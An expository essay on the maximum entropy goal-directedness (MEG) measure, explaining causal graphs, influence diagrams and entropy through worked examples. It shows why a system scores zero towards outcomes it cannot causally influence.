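# Goal-directedness and causal influence: why a measure should count only what an agent can affect

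## Goals, causal graphs and choices

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as if it were trying to steer the world towards some outcome. The term applies to animals, people, companies and computer programs, whether or not they have an inner life. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use it as their working definition of agency in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study AI systems. Much of the interest in goal-directedness comes from AI safety, since many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals.

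In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is based on how well a goal predicts what a system does. They also proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

A system's behaviour can be correlated with an outcome that the system does not pursue. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any object could, but nobody would call the reduced flow its goal. A firm that sets its price where profit is highest also does as well as it can on an outcome, but profit is the reason for its price. Sometimes the behaviour has no effect on the outcome at all. People carry umbrellas on days when it later rains, so an observer who had only the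 records could predict the umbrellas rather well by supposing that people carry them to make it rain.

### The intentional stance

MEG takes its idea of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance skips the physical detail and assumes that the thing works as its makers intended. For example, most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do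 whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

Dennett claims that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system does, then the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense, and there is nothing more to having them. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. The predictions need not be exact. A typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, so assuming that an opponent wants to win narrows the options considerably, even when it doesn't identify a single move.

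Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance fits everything, even the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, which it does. Dennett answers that this description gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

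So ascribing a goal is justified only if it improves on what one could predict without it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure therefore compares the goal's predictions with those of the uniform policy, which picks every available action with equal probability. They also make the ascription a matter of degree, since some predictions are better than others. Kenton and colleagues drew on another of Dennett's ideas, that agents are systems moved by reasons, to develop an experimental test. An agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences, whereas the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

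Predicting behavior from a goal requires some causal knowledge. To predict what a mouse that wants cheese will do, one has to know which movements lead to cheese. MacDermott and colleagues go further and treat pursuing a goal as having a particular causal effect on the environment, so they define their measure on causal models. They acknowledge that this view is common in philosophy but not universal.

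### A mouse, some cheese and three arrows

In their running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. S is the position of the cheese, D is the mouse's move, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

Now draw the three variables and join them with arrows. One arrow runs from S to D, because what the mouse sees affects where it goes. Two more run into T, from S and from D, because the result depends both on where the cheese lies and on where the mouse goes. (D here records "left" or "right". If it recorded "towards the cheese" or "away from it", D alone would settle T and the arrow from S to T would drop out. The same situation can have different graphs, depending on how one cuts it into variables.)

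A drawing of this sort is a causal graph. Each arrow stands for a direct causal effect, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with an arrow directly into it. Its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward. D has one parent, S, and one descendant, T. The position of the cheese is not a descendant of the move, since nothing the mouse does changes where the cheese was.

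A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with numbers attached. For each variable it has a probability distribution given the variable's parents, and the product of these is the probability of a whole course of events:

P(s, d, t) = P(s) · P(d | s) · P(t | s, d)

Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. Then four courses of events are possible.

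| Cheese (S) | Move (D) | Result (T) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | cheese | 0.4 |
| left | right | no cheese | 0.1 |
| right | left | no cheese | 0.1 |
| right | right | cheese | 0.4 |

### Observing a move and forcing it

An observer who cannot see the cheese watches the mouse go left. The mouse goes left with probability 0.5, and the probability that it goes left and the cheese is also on the left is 0.4. The observer should therefore raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.5 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

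Suppose instead that an experimenter pushes the mouse to the left without looking at the cheese. The probability that the cheese is on the left stays at 0.5, because the push had nothing to do with the cheese. This is an intervention, and the usual notation for it is do(D = left). Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, describe it as surgery on the model: one removes the mechanism that normally sets the variable, puts the chosen value in its place, and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the product above, this means striking out the factor for D:

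P(s, t | do(d)) = P(s) · P(t | s, d)

In one example, the season affects both whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain. Someone who turns the sprinkler on can't infer either, because their action affects only the sprinkler's descendants, which are the wetness and slipperiness of the pavement.

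One variable has causal influence on another if, in at least one situation, setting it to a different value changes the other's probability distribution. The mouse's move influences whether it gets the cheese because, when the cheese is on the left, pushing the mouse left guarantees that it gets the cheese and pushing it right guarantees that it doesn't. Averaging over both positions of the cheese would hide this difference, since the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and each push therefore succeeds with probability 0.5.

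There is no such situation between D and S. The two are strongly correlated, but no push moves the cheese. The same holds wherever two variables share a cause and no arrow leads from the first to the second. Forcing the first doesn't change the second, though observing the first may reveal a lot about the second. This is a classical result, and *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of it.

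The graph alone can rule out influence. If Y is not a descendant of X, no intervention on X changes Y, whatever the probabilities are. If Y is a descendant, X may affect it, but the size of the effect depends on the probabilities and can be zero.

### When one variable carries information about another

We can also tell from a causal graph when one variable must be uninformative about another, given what an observer already knows. The rule is called d-separation, and Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe it in terms of paths. A path is any route along the arrows, in either direction, that does not visit a variable twice. The rule depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along a path.

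- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information passes through B until the observer knows B, and then it stops.
- In a collider (A → B ← C), where two arrows meet head to head, no information passes until the observer knows B or one of its descendants, and then it starts.

A path is blocked if information stops anywhere along it. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent, given what the observer knows, for any choice of probabilities in the graph. If a path between them is open, at least one choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

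The sprinkler graph has all three patterns. Once one knows that the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on gives no further information about whether the pavement is slippery (a chain). The sprinkler is informative about rain through the season, but not once one knows the season (a fork). If one then also learns that the pavement is wet, the sprinkler becomes informative about rain again, because a running sprinkler explains the wetness and makes rain less likely (a collider).

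It follows that, given its parents, a variable is independent of everything else except its descendants. This matters particularly for choices. For example, the mouse's world could include a lamp that lights up when the cheese is on the left, with an arrow from S to the lamp and no others. The mouse's move and the lamp are correlated, but an observer who already knows where the cheese is learns nothing about the lamp from the move, because both paths between the move and the lamp run through S.

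### From a graph to a decision

The causal Bayesian network treats the mouse's move, D, as a variable like any other, with its own fixed probabilities, so nothing yet marks it as a choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram (CID) as a causal graph whose variables are divided into decision variables, utility variables, and the rest, which are usually called chance variables. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it chooses, so the arrow from S to D now means that the mouse sees the cheese before it moves.

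A CID also leaves out the probabilities of its decisions. A policy supplies them by giving the probability that the system chooses each action, given what it observes. For example, a policy could be to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, or to toss a coin. The diagram and a policy together form a full causal Bayesian network again.

To make a CID of the mouse's situation, one takes D as the decision variable and T as the target variable, the variable that one supposes the mouse to care about. Then one adds a utility variable U, with an arrow from T. MacDermott and colleagues let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Such a rule, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the supposed goal, is a utility function. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the policy makes each outcome. For the mouse that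 goes the right way with probability 0.8 it is

0.8 · (+1) + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6

A mouse that moves at random has an expected utility of 0, and one that always goes to the cheese has an expected utility of 1.

The first three variables describe events in the squares, while U is a hypothesis about the mouse, which the modeller adds to see how well it predicts D. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues connect this step to Dennett, saying that a causal graph can represent his physical stance and an influence diagram his intentional stance. The influence diagram keeps the causal facts in the causal graph. The cheese is on the left half the time whatever the policy, and in general, changing the policy does not change the distribution of a variable that is not a descendant of the decision.

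### How random a policy is

A supposed goal rarely fixes a single action. Real mice take wrong turns, and a mouse that wants cheese and gets it four times out of five still seems to want it. Predictions from a goal therefore have to be probabilities, and comparing them calls for a measure of how random a policy is. The standard one is entropy. For a choice among actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

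H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8,

H = −(0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2) ≈ 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for two actions. If one action is certain to be chosen, the entropy is zero.

The entropy of a policy is the entropy of the choice given what the system observes, averaged over possible observations and summed over decisions if there are several. A mouse that always goes to the cheese will move left half the time and right half the time if the cheese is equally often on each side. To someone who cannot see the cheese, each move looks as random as a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The mouse's policy has an entropy of zero, because the mouse observes where the cheese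 is and that position determines its move.

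## How maximum entropy goal-directedness is calculated

MacDermott and colleagues do not assume that only perfect agents have goals, so they derive a family of policies from a utility function, one for each level of success. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the best-fitting policy in this family predicts the agent's actual policy than the uniform policy does.

### The most random policy at each level of success

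The calculation starts with the attainable expected utilities, which are all the values that at least one policy achieves. With +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, a mouse that gets the cheese with probability q has an expected utility of

q · (+1) + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the attainable values run from −1 to 1.

Different policies can have the same expected utility. A mouse has an expected utility of 0.6 if it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on. A second mouse also gets 0.6 if it always goes to the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but does so with probability only 0.6 when the cheese is on the right. For each attainable expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues keep the policy with the highest entropy. For 0.6, this is the first mouse's policy, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.34 for the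 second mouse's. The maximum entropy policies for all the attainable values make up the family of predictions.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness uses the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, because anything less random would need a further assumption. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why a mouse should be better at finding it on the left, so an observer who predicted that difference would be assuming something about the mouse besides its goal and its level of success. The choice follows the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to pick the most uncertain distribution that satisfies the known constraints.

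The maximum entropy principle also has a justification from game theory. Suppose an observer knows only the average of some quantity and must announce probabilities for the possible outcomes. The observer's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, explain that announcing the maximum entropy distribution minimizes the worst possible expected penalty. They take no side on whether one should use the principle, and they note that its rationale is controversial and that it can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities given evidence.

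*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended this guarantee to sequences of decisions in which the agent learns more as it goes. Its entropy, like the policy entropy defined earlier, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. If it also counted the environment's randomness, the policy with the highest entropy would tend to choose actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

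For a single decision, every maximum entropy policy has the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Z(s)

Here E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of action d when the system observes s, and Z(s) is the sum of exp(β · E[U | d, s]) over all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the policy favours actions of higher utility. At β = 0 the policy is uniform. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best actions, and when β is negative it favours the worst ones. Moving β from minus infinity to infinity takes the policy through every attainable expected utility. For the mouse, the probability of going to the cheese is

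q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

### Scoring the predictions

To score a prediction, one lets the system act according to its actual policy π and takes the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each action. These logarithms are never positive, and the closer they are to zero, the better the prediction. Their average is the predictive accuracy. The uniform policy always has an accuracy of −log n when there are n available actions. MEG takes the best accuracy in the family and subtracts this baseline:

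MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S)] + log n

For several decisions, one adds up the accuracies and the values of log n. An observer who has recordings of runs but not the policy itself can average over the runs instead.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the accuracy of a predictor that goes there with probability q is

0.8 · log q + 0.2 · log(1 − q)

The table gives some members of the family.

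| Predictor's chance of going to the cheese | Its expected utility | β | Accuracy | Gain over uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −1.33 | −0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.30 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best predictor goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, just as the mouse does. Its β is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes e^β = 2 and e^−β = 0.5, so the probability is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. Predictors that are too confident score badly because they give a very low probability to the mouse's wrong turns.

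MacDermott and colleagues label each maximum entropy policy with its expected utility, but they mistakenly label this one 0.8, which is its probability of going to the cheese. Its expected utility is 0.6. A policy with an expected utility of 0.8 would go to the cheese nine times out of ten and, as the table shows, would predict the mouse less well. The score of 0.19 is still correct.

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, accuracy keeps improving as β grows. In the limit, the predictor gives every move the mouse makes a probability of 1, so the accuracy is 0 and the score is 0.69.

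MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each run with the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is seeking the cheese, since a random mouse would make the same move only half the time. Twenty runs multiply the odds by about a million. With the 0.8 mouse, each run multiplies the odds by about 1.2 on average (e^0.19), and twenty runs multiply them by about 47.

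### The score depends only on expected utility

In the table, the best predictor has the same expected utility as the mouse. The same holds in any Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. There the maximum entropy policies keep the form above, except that a quantity that also takes account of later steps replaces E[U | d, s]. (The method for computing it is called soft value iteration.) MacDermott and colleagues show that when β increases, the accuracy of π_β changes at the rate

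E_π[U] − E_π_β[U]

The derivative of predictive accuracy with respect to β is the expected utility of the actual policy minus that of the predictor. Raising β therefore improves the prediction while the predictor has lower expected utility than the actual policy, and worsens it once the predictor has higher expected utility. Accuracy is concave in β, so it has no second peak, and the best predictor is the one whose expected utility matches that of the actual policy. β has to go to infinity to match the best possible policy and to minus infinity to match the worst.

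This leads to a simpler formula for MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues do not state but which follows from their results. Take a single decision first. The logarithm of the predictor's probability is

log π_β(d | s) = β · E[U | d, s] − log Z(s)

and averaging over what the system observes and does gives

accuracy = β · E_π[U] − E[log Z(S)]

The last term is the same for every policy, because a choice doesn't change what the system observed before making it. So for a given β, the accuracy depends on the actual policy only through its expected utility. The best predictor has the same expected utility as the actual policy, and therefore it predicts the actual policy exactly as well as it predicts itself. The accuracy with which a policy predicts itself is minus its entropy. Since the best predictor is also the most random policy at that expected utility,

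MEG_U(π) = (sum of log n over the decisions) − (highest entropy of any policy with the same expected utility as π)

The same argument applies to sequences of decisions. Gleave and Toyer calculate the average log-probability that a soft-optimal policy assigns to another agent's behaviour. The terms for the intermediate states cancel in pairs, leaving the agent's expected total reward minus a value for the starting state. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so again only its expected utility matters. Grünwald and Dawid show the corresponding result for a single prediction, where the maximum entropy distribution has the same expected penalty under every distribution with the required average.

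For the 0.8 mouse, the highest entropy at an expected utility of 0.6 is 0.50 nats, so its score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, as before. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19, because the hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese predicts both mice equally well. The lopsided mouse's moves are easier to predict than the even-handed mouse's, but only for someone who knows it prefers the left.

A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, and it gets the cheese half the time. Its expected utility is 0, the same as that of a mouse that moves at random. The highest entropy at that value is 0.69 nats, so the score is zero. The original definition gives the same answer. A predictor that goes to the cheese with probability q gives the mouse's actual move a probability of q when the cheese is on the left and 1 − q when it is on the right. Its accuracy is

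0.5 · log q + 0.5 · log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.5, where the predictor is the uniform policy. Supposing that this mouse wants cheese is no help in predicting it.

More generally, MEG is zero exactly when a policy has the same expected utility as the uniform policy. Only the uniform policy has the highest possible entropy at every decision, so the two terms in the formula are equal only if the uniform policy is among those with the same expected utility. If the system can't influence the utility, all policies have the same expected utility and therefore zero MEG.

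For a fixed β, accuracy is a linear function of a policy's expected utility. MEG equals the highest of these lines at each expected utility, plus a constant, so it is lowest at the uniform policy's expected utility and rises in either direction from there.

### Rescaling the utility function

A utility function usually has no natural zero or unit. A hypothesis on which cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1 describes the same preference as one on which they are worth 100 and 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with a·U + b, where a is any number except zero, does not change any policy's MEG. Two policies have the same expected utility on the new scale exactly when they do on the old one, so the groups of policies with equal expected utility stay the same, and so does the most random policy in each group. Only β changes; for example, doubling the mouse's utilities to +2 and −2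 lowers the best β from 0.69 to 0.35 and leaves the predictions identical.

Rescaling does matter in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted MEG. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, whereas MEG measures how well a goal accounts for the behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues choose a set of features, such as how often an agent visits each place, and find the most random policy that matches the agent's average on every feature. This also gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features can be read as a utility function. A utility function that isn't such a sum can go into the same formula. Gleave and Toyer say this appears to work well in practice, although it loses the justification from maximum entropy. Because there is no separate β to adjust, doubling the utilities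 makes the predicted policy more sharply peaked, which changes its accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues give accuracies of −0.13 for U and −0.018 for 2U, which are correct for the perfect mouse. For the 0.8 mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the −0.69 of a coin toss.

### The highest and lowest scores

MEG is never negative, because the predictors always include the uniform policy, which is the baseline and so scores 0. It is also never more than the sum of log n over the decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, because the best possible prediction gives probability 1 to every action the agent takes. The mouse has one decision with two actions, so its score can't exceed 0.69. A mouse with ten such decisions could score up to 6.93. A longer task gives an agent more chances to show that it has a goal, so a score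 close to the maximum in one task can be far from it in another.

A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy. The score is lower when several policies are optimal, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when it is easier to achieve by chance. For example, suppose a mouse can go to any of four squares, two of which have equally good cheese. A mouse that always goes to one of these two is as successful as possible, but the most random policy with the same success chooses evenly between them and has an entropy of log 2. The score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, half of the maximum, log 4 = 1.39.

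### Pursuing a goal or avoiding it

The number a in the rescaling rule may be negative, so U and −U always give the same score. A mouse that goes away from the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19, the same as one that goes towards it with that probability. Its best predictor has β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a policy's performance is to be accidental, and a mouse that avoids cheese so regularly is probably not doing so by accident.

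They also describe a signed variant for anyone who would rather call this negative goal-directedness. One multiplies MEG by the sign of

E_π[U] − E_uniform[U]

so that any policy that does worse than random gets a negative score. The cheese-avoiding mouse then scores −0.19. With this variant, rescaling by a negative number reverses the sign of the score. The paper uses the unsigned version for simplicity.

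The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) can also be negative, but unlike MEG, it adjusts for lack of skill. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could have achieved by fully using its capabilities. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random is negative. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the best possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best. MEG includes predictors for every level of competence, so an imperfect mouse can still score above zero. But it scores lower than a perfect mouse, whether its wrong turns come from poor eyesight or lack of interest.

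### When the goal is unknown

Often an observer suspects that a system has a goal but can't say exactly what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, the observer calculates MEG for each utility function in a class and takes the highest score.

One way to choose the class of utility functions is to name the target variables the system might care about and include every utility function of those variables. For the mouse, T records only whether it gets the cheese. Rescaling a utility function makes no difference, so there are only three to consider: one that is higher with cheese, one that is higher without it, and one that is the same either way. The 0.8 mouse scores 0.19 on the first two and 0 on the third, so its goal-directedness towards T is 0.19.

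In this case too, a policy for a single decision has zero goal-directedness towards T exactly when T has the same probability distribution as under the uniform policy. If the policy made any outcome of T more or less likely than the uniform policy does, a utility function that gave 1 to that outcome and 0 to the others would produce a positive score. The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese exactly as often as a random mouse, so it scores zero towards T under every utility function.

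MacDermott and colleagues compared known and unknown utilities in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns in which an agent must reach a goal in the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the goal-directedness of an optimal policy each time. With respect to the actual reward, the score fell from 37.8 for one square to 18.9 for four, because more policies do well when the goal is easy to reach. They then used a small neural network to search for the utility function over states that best predicted the policy, and the scores for the functions it found stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the actual reward did.

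The search may miss the best utility function, in which case the result is only a lower bound. This seems to have happened with the single goal square, where the network's average score was 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the actual reward.

The result also depends on the choice of target variables. If the target is the mouse's move, a utility function that favours "left" perfectly predicts the mouse that always goes left, and its score rises from 0 to the maximum of 0.69. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the class of utility functions is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by choosing target variables, such as the states of an MDP, that leave out the system's own actions.

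## Why influence is required and correlation is not enough

At the opposite extreme from a system's own actions are variables that it cannot affect at all, such as the weather, or the place where somebody has already put the cheese. Every system scores zero towards these. MacDermott and colleagues prove this as Proposition 3.3 of their paper, under the heading "No goal-directedness without causal influence":

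If no parent of a utility variable is a descendant of a decision, then MEG_U(π) = 0 for every policy π.

The wording works only if a decision counts as one of its own descendants. Take the mouse that always goes left, and a utility function that gives 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The decision D is the only parent of the utility U. If D were not its own descendant, the condition would hold and the proposition would imply a score of zero, but this mouse scores 0.69. Everitt and colleagues allow directed paths of length zero, so every variable is its own descendant. Stating the condition as the proof uses it, that no utility variable is a descendant of a decision, also avoids the problem.

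### The argument for the requirement

The case for the requirement rests on three premises.

1. To pursue a goal is to act for the sake of an effect on it.
2. If a system's actions have no effect on an outcome, then supposing that it acts for the sake of such effects gives no reason to expect one action more than another.
3. A supposed goal earns credit only to the extent that it improves predictions.

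It follows that a system earns no credit for a goal it cannot affect.

Premise 3 is Dennett's answer to the objection about the lectern. To see why premise 2 is plausible, suppose that a mouse wants a lamp in another room to come on, but neither of its two possible moves affects the lamp. Learning what the mouse wants would not help an observer who knows this predict its next move. This assumes that the observer reasons from the true effects of each move. If the mouse wrongly believed that going left would switch on the lamp, someone who knew about that belief could predict its move very well, which is why failed attempts are an obvious source of objections.

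Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on premise 1. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) similarly defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and a system cannot steer what it cannot affect. But some philosophers think it can be rational to choose an action because it would be good evidence of a desired outcome, even if the action does nothing to cause that outcome. They have reason to reject the premise.

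### The proof

If a system makes a single decision D, its parents in the graph are what the system observes, s. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything except its descendants. So if a utility variable U is not a descendant of D, the action d gives no information about U once s is known. E[U | d, s] is then the same for every action d, and all policies have the same expected utility.

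If only one expected utility is attainable, the family of predictors contains only the uniform policy, because that is the most random policy. The best predictor is then the same as the baseline, so the score is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues infer that U is independent of the whole set of decisions, given everything observed at any decision. This step can fail when there are several decisions, although the proposition is still true.

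For example, suppose a mouse cannot see the cheese and makes two moves. After the first move (D₁), it learns from a smell (O) whether it went the right way, and then it makes the second (D₂). The utility is 1 if the cheese was on the left from the start and 0 otherwise, so the mouse cannot affect it. The smell is a collider because it depends on both the first move and the position of the cheese (S). An observer who knows that the smell was favourable and that the mouse went left can infer that the cheese is on the left. The first move is therefore informative about the utility, given the smell.

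A proof that covers this case starts from the probability of a whole course of events:

P(s, d₁, o, d₂) = P(s) · π(d₁) · P(o | s, d₁) · π(d₂ | o)

To find the distribution of S, we sum over the other variables, starting with the last. Only the factor π(d₂ | o) contains d₂, and it sums to 1. Of the remaining factors, only P(o | s, d₁) contains o, and it also sums to 1. Then π(d₁) sums to 1 in the same way. This leaves P(s), which doesn't depend on the policy.

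The same method works in any CID. Call a variable out of reach if it is neither a decision nor a descendant of one. The parents of an out-of-reach variable are all out of reach too, since an arrow from a decision or its descendant would make the variable a descendant itself. One can therefore list the variables so that the out-of-reach ones come first and each variable comes after its parents. Summing from the end of the list removes one factor at a time, including every factor that belongs to the policy, and leaves

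P(out-of-reach variables) = product of P(v | parents of v) over those variables

Forcing the decisions to fixed values gives the same result. The formula for interventions, known as truncated factorisation, removes the decisions' factors, and the remaining factors sum out as before. If the decisions cannot affect any utility variable, each one has the same expected value under all policies, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

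The result also holds when the goal is unknown. If the agent's decisions can't affect any of the target variables, the score is zero for every utility function over those variables, so the highest score is zero too. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can be positive only if at least one target variable is a descendant of a decision.

### The umbrella

Someone looks at the sky every morning and takes an umbrella exactly when it is cloudy. Half of all days are cloudy. It rains with probability 0.9 on a cloudy day and 0.1 on a clear one. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from the clouds to the umbrella and another from the clouds to the rain, but no arrow connects the umbrella and the rain.

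Rain and taking the umbrella are still strongly correlated. Mutual information, a standard measure of this, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. It rains on half of all days, so the entropy of rain is 0.69 nats. Knowing whether the person took the umbrella reduces that entropy to 0.33 nats, the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The mutual information is the difference, 0.37 nats.

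This number can be read as a score for prediction. Suppose an observer knows whether it rained and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person having an umbrella on rainy days and 0.1 on dry ones. On average, this observer scores 0.37 nats higher than someone who always assigns a probability of 0.5. That is almost twice the score of the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Under a measure that rewarded correlation, the person would count as trying to bring about rain, and would score higher for rain than the mouse does for cheese.

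To calculate MEG for rain, let the utility be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. On a cloudy day the expected utility is 0.9 with the umbrella and 0.9 without it. The predicted probability of taking it is

exp(0.9β) / (exp(0.9β) + exp(0.9β)) = 1/2

for every β. On a clear day 0.1 replaces 0.9 and the result is again 1/2. The best prediction is no better than a coin toss, so the score is zero.

Now suppose the person wants to stay dry but dislikes carrying the umbrella. Getting wet has a utility of −1, carrying the umbrella has a utility of −0.3, and the umbrella always keeps the person dry.

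| Sky | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Clear | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Taking the umbrella exactly when there are clouds is the only optimal policy, so it gets the maximum score for two actions, 0.69. The predictors' gain over the uniform policy approaches this score as β grows, from 0.51 at β = 5 to 0.63 at β = 10.

Any penalty between 0.1 and 0.9 for carrying the umbrella gives the same score. If there were no penalty, the best policy would be to take the umbrella every day, so leaving it at home in clear weather would count as a mistake, and the score would be 0.23.

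The zero for rain depends on having the right causal graph. A modeller in a cloudier place, where 70 per cent of days are cloudy, might have no record of the clouds and wrongly draw an arrow from the umbrella to the rain. If it rained on 90 per cent of the days with an umbrella and 10 per cent of those without, the modeller would conclude that umbrellas cause rain and that the person, who takes one on 70 per cent of days, is mildly directed towards rain, with a score of 0.08. The modeller could not discover the mistake from the records of umbrellas and rain, but could do so by handing out umbrellas at random, because it would then rain equally often with and without them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore list the need to run different policies in the environment as a limitation of MEG, since observational data alone are not enough to compute it.

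### Earlier versions of the requirement

The philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright gave an account of purpose in the 1960s and 1970s that already required influence. As Koons (1998) summarises it, B occurs for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. Taking an umbrella doesn't tend to bring about rain, so nobody takes one for the sake of rain. It does tend to keep people dry, and that is why they take it. The rock in the pipe tends to reduce the flow of water, but that isn't why it is there.

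Proposition 3.3 corresponds to the condition that B tends to bring about G. MEG has no separate test for the "because" condition. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett in treating a system as moved by a reason if that reason helps predict what the system does.

*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, a reply to Wright that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, raises several objections to his account. One is that it can't handle behaviour directed toward impossible goals, which is a problem for any requirement of influence. Another is that it does not remove the threat of reverse causation, in which a later result would have to explain earlier behaviour. MEG avoids the second problem because its predictions depend on the probability of each result given each action, and these probabilities are already fixed when the system acts. For example, an umbrella's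 usefulness in rain explains why someone takes it on a cloudy day, even if no rain falls.

Work on influence diagrams contains a more formal version of the same idea. Everitt and colleagues consider only the utility variables that are descendants of a decision when determining whether an observation could help the decision-maker. If a person cared only about whether it rained, looking at the sky would not help them decide whether to take an umbrella, however well clouds predict rain. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) call a decision D′ strategically relevant to D if finding the best rule for D requires considering the rule at D′. A player whose decision cannot affect their own utility therefore need not consider anyone else's rule, because every rule for their own decision is equally good.

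Proposition 3.3 is most closely related to work on control incentives. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between wanting control of a variable and having a reason to use one's decision to control it. A variable has value of control if the decision-maker would do better by setting how it behaves. Rain has value of control for the person with the umbrella because, if they could stop the rain, they could stay dry and leave the umbrella at home, which would raise their expected utility from −0.2 to 0.

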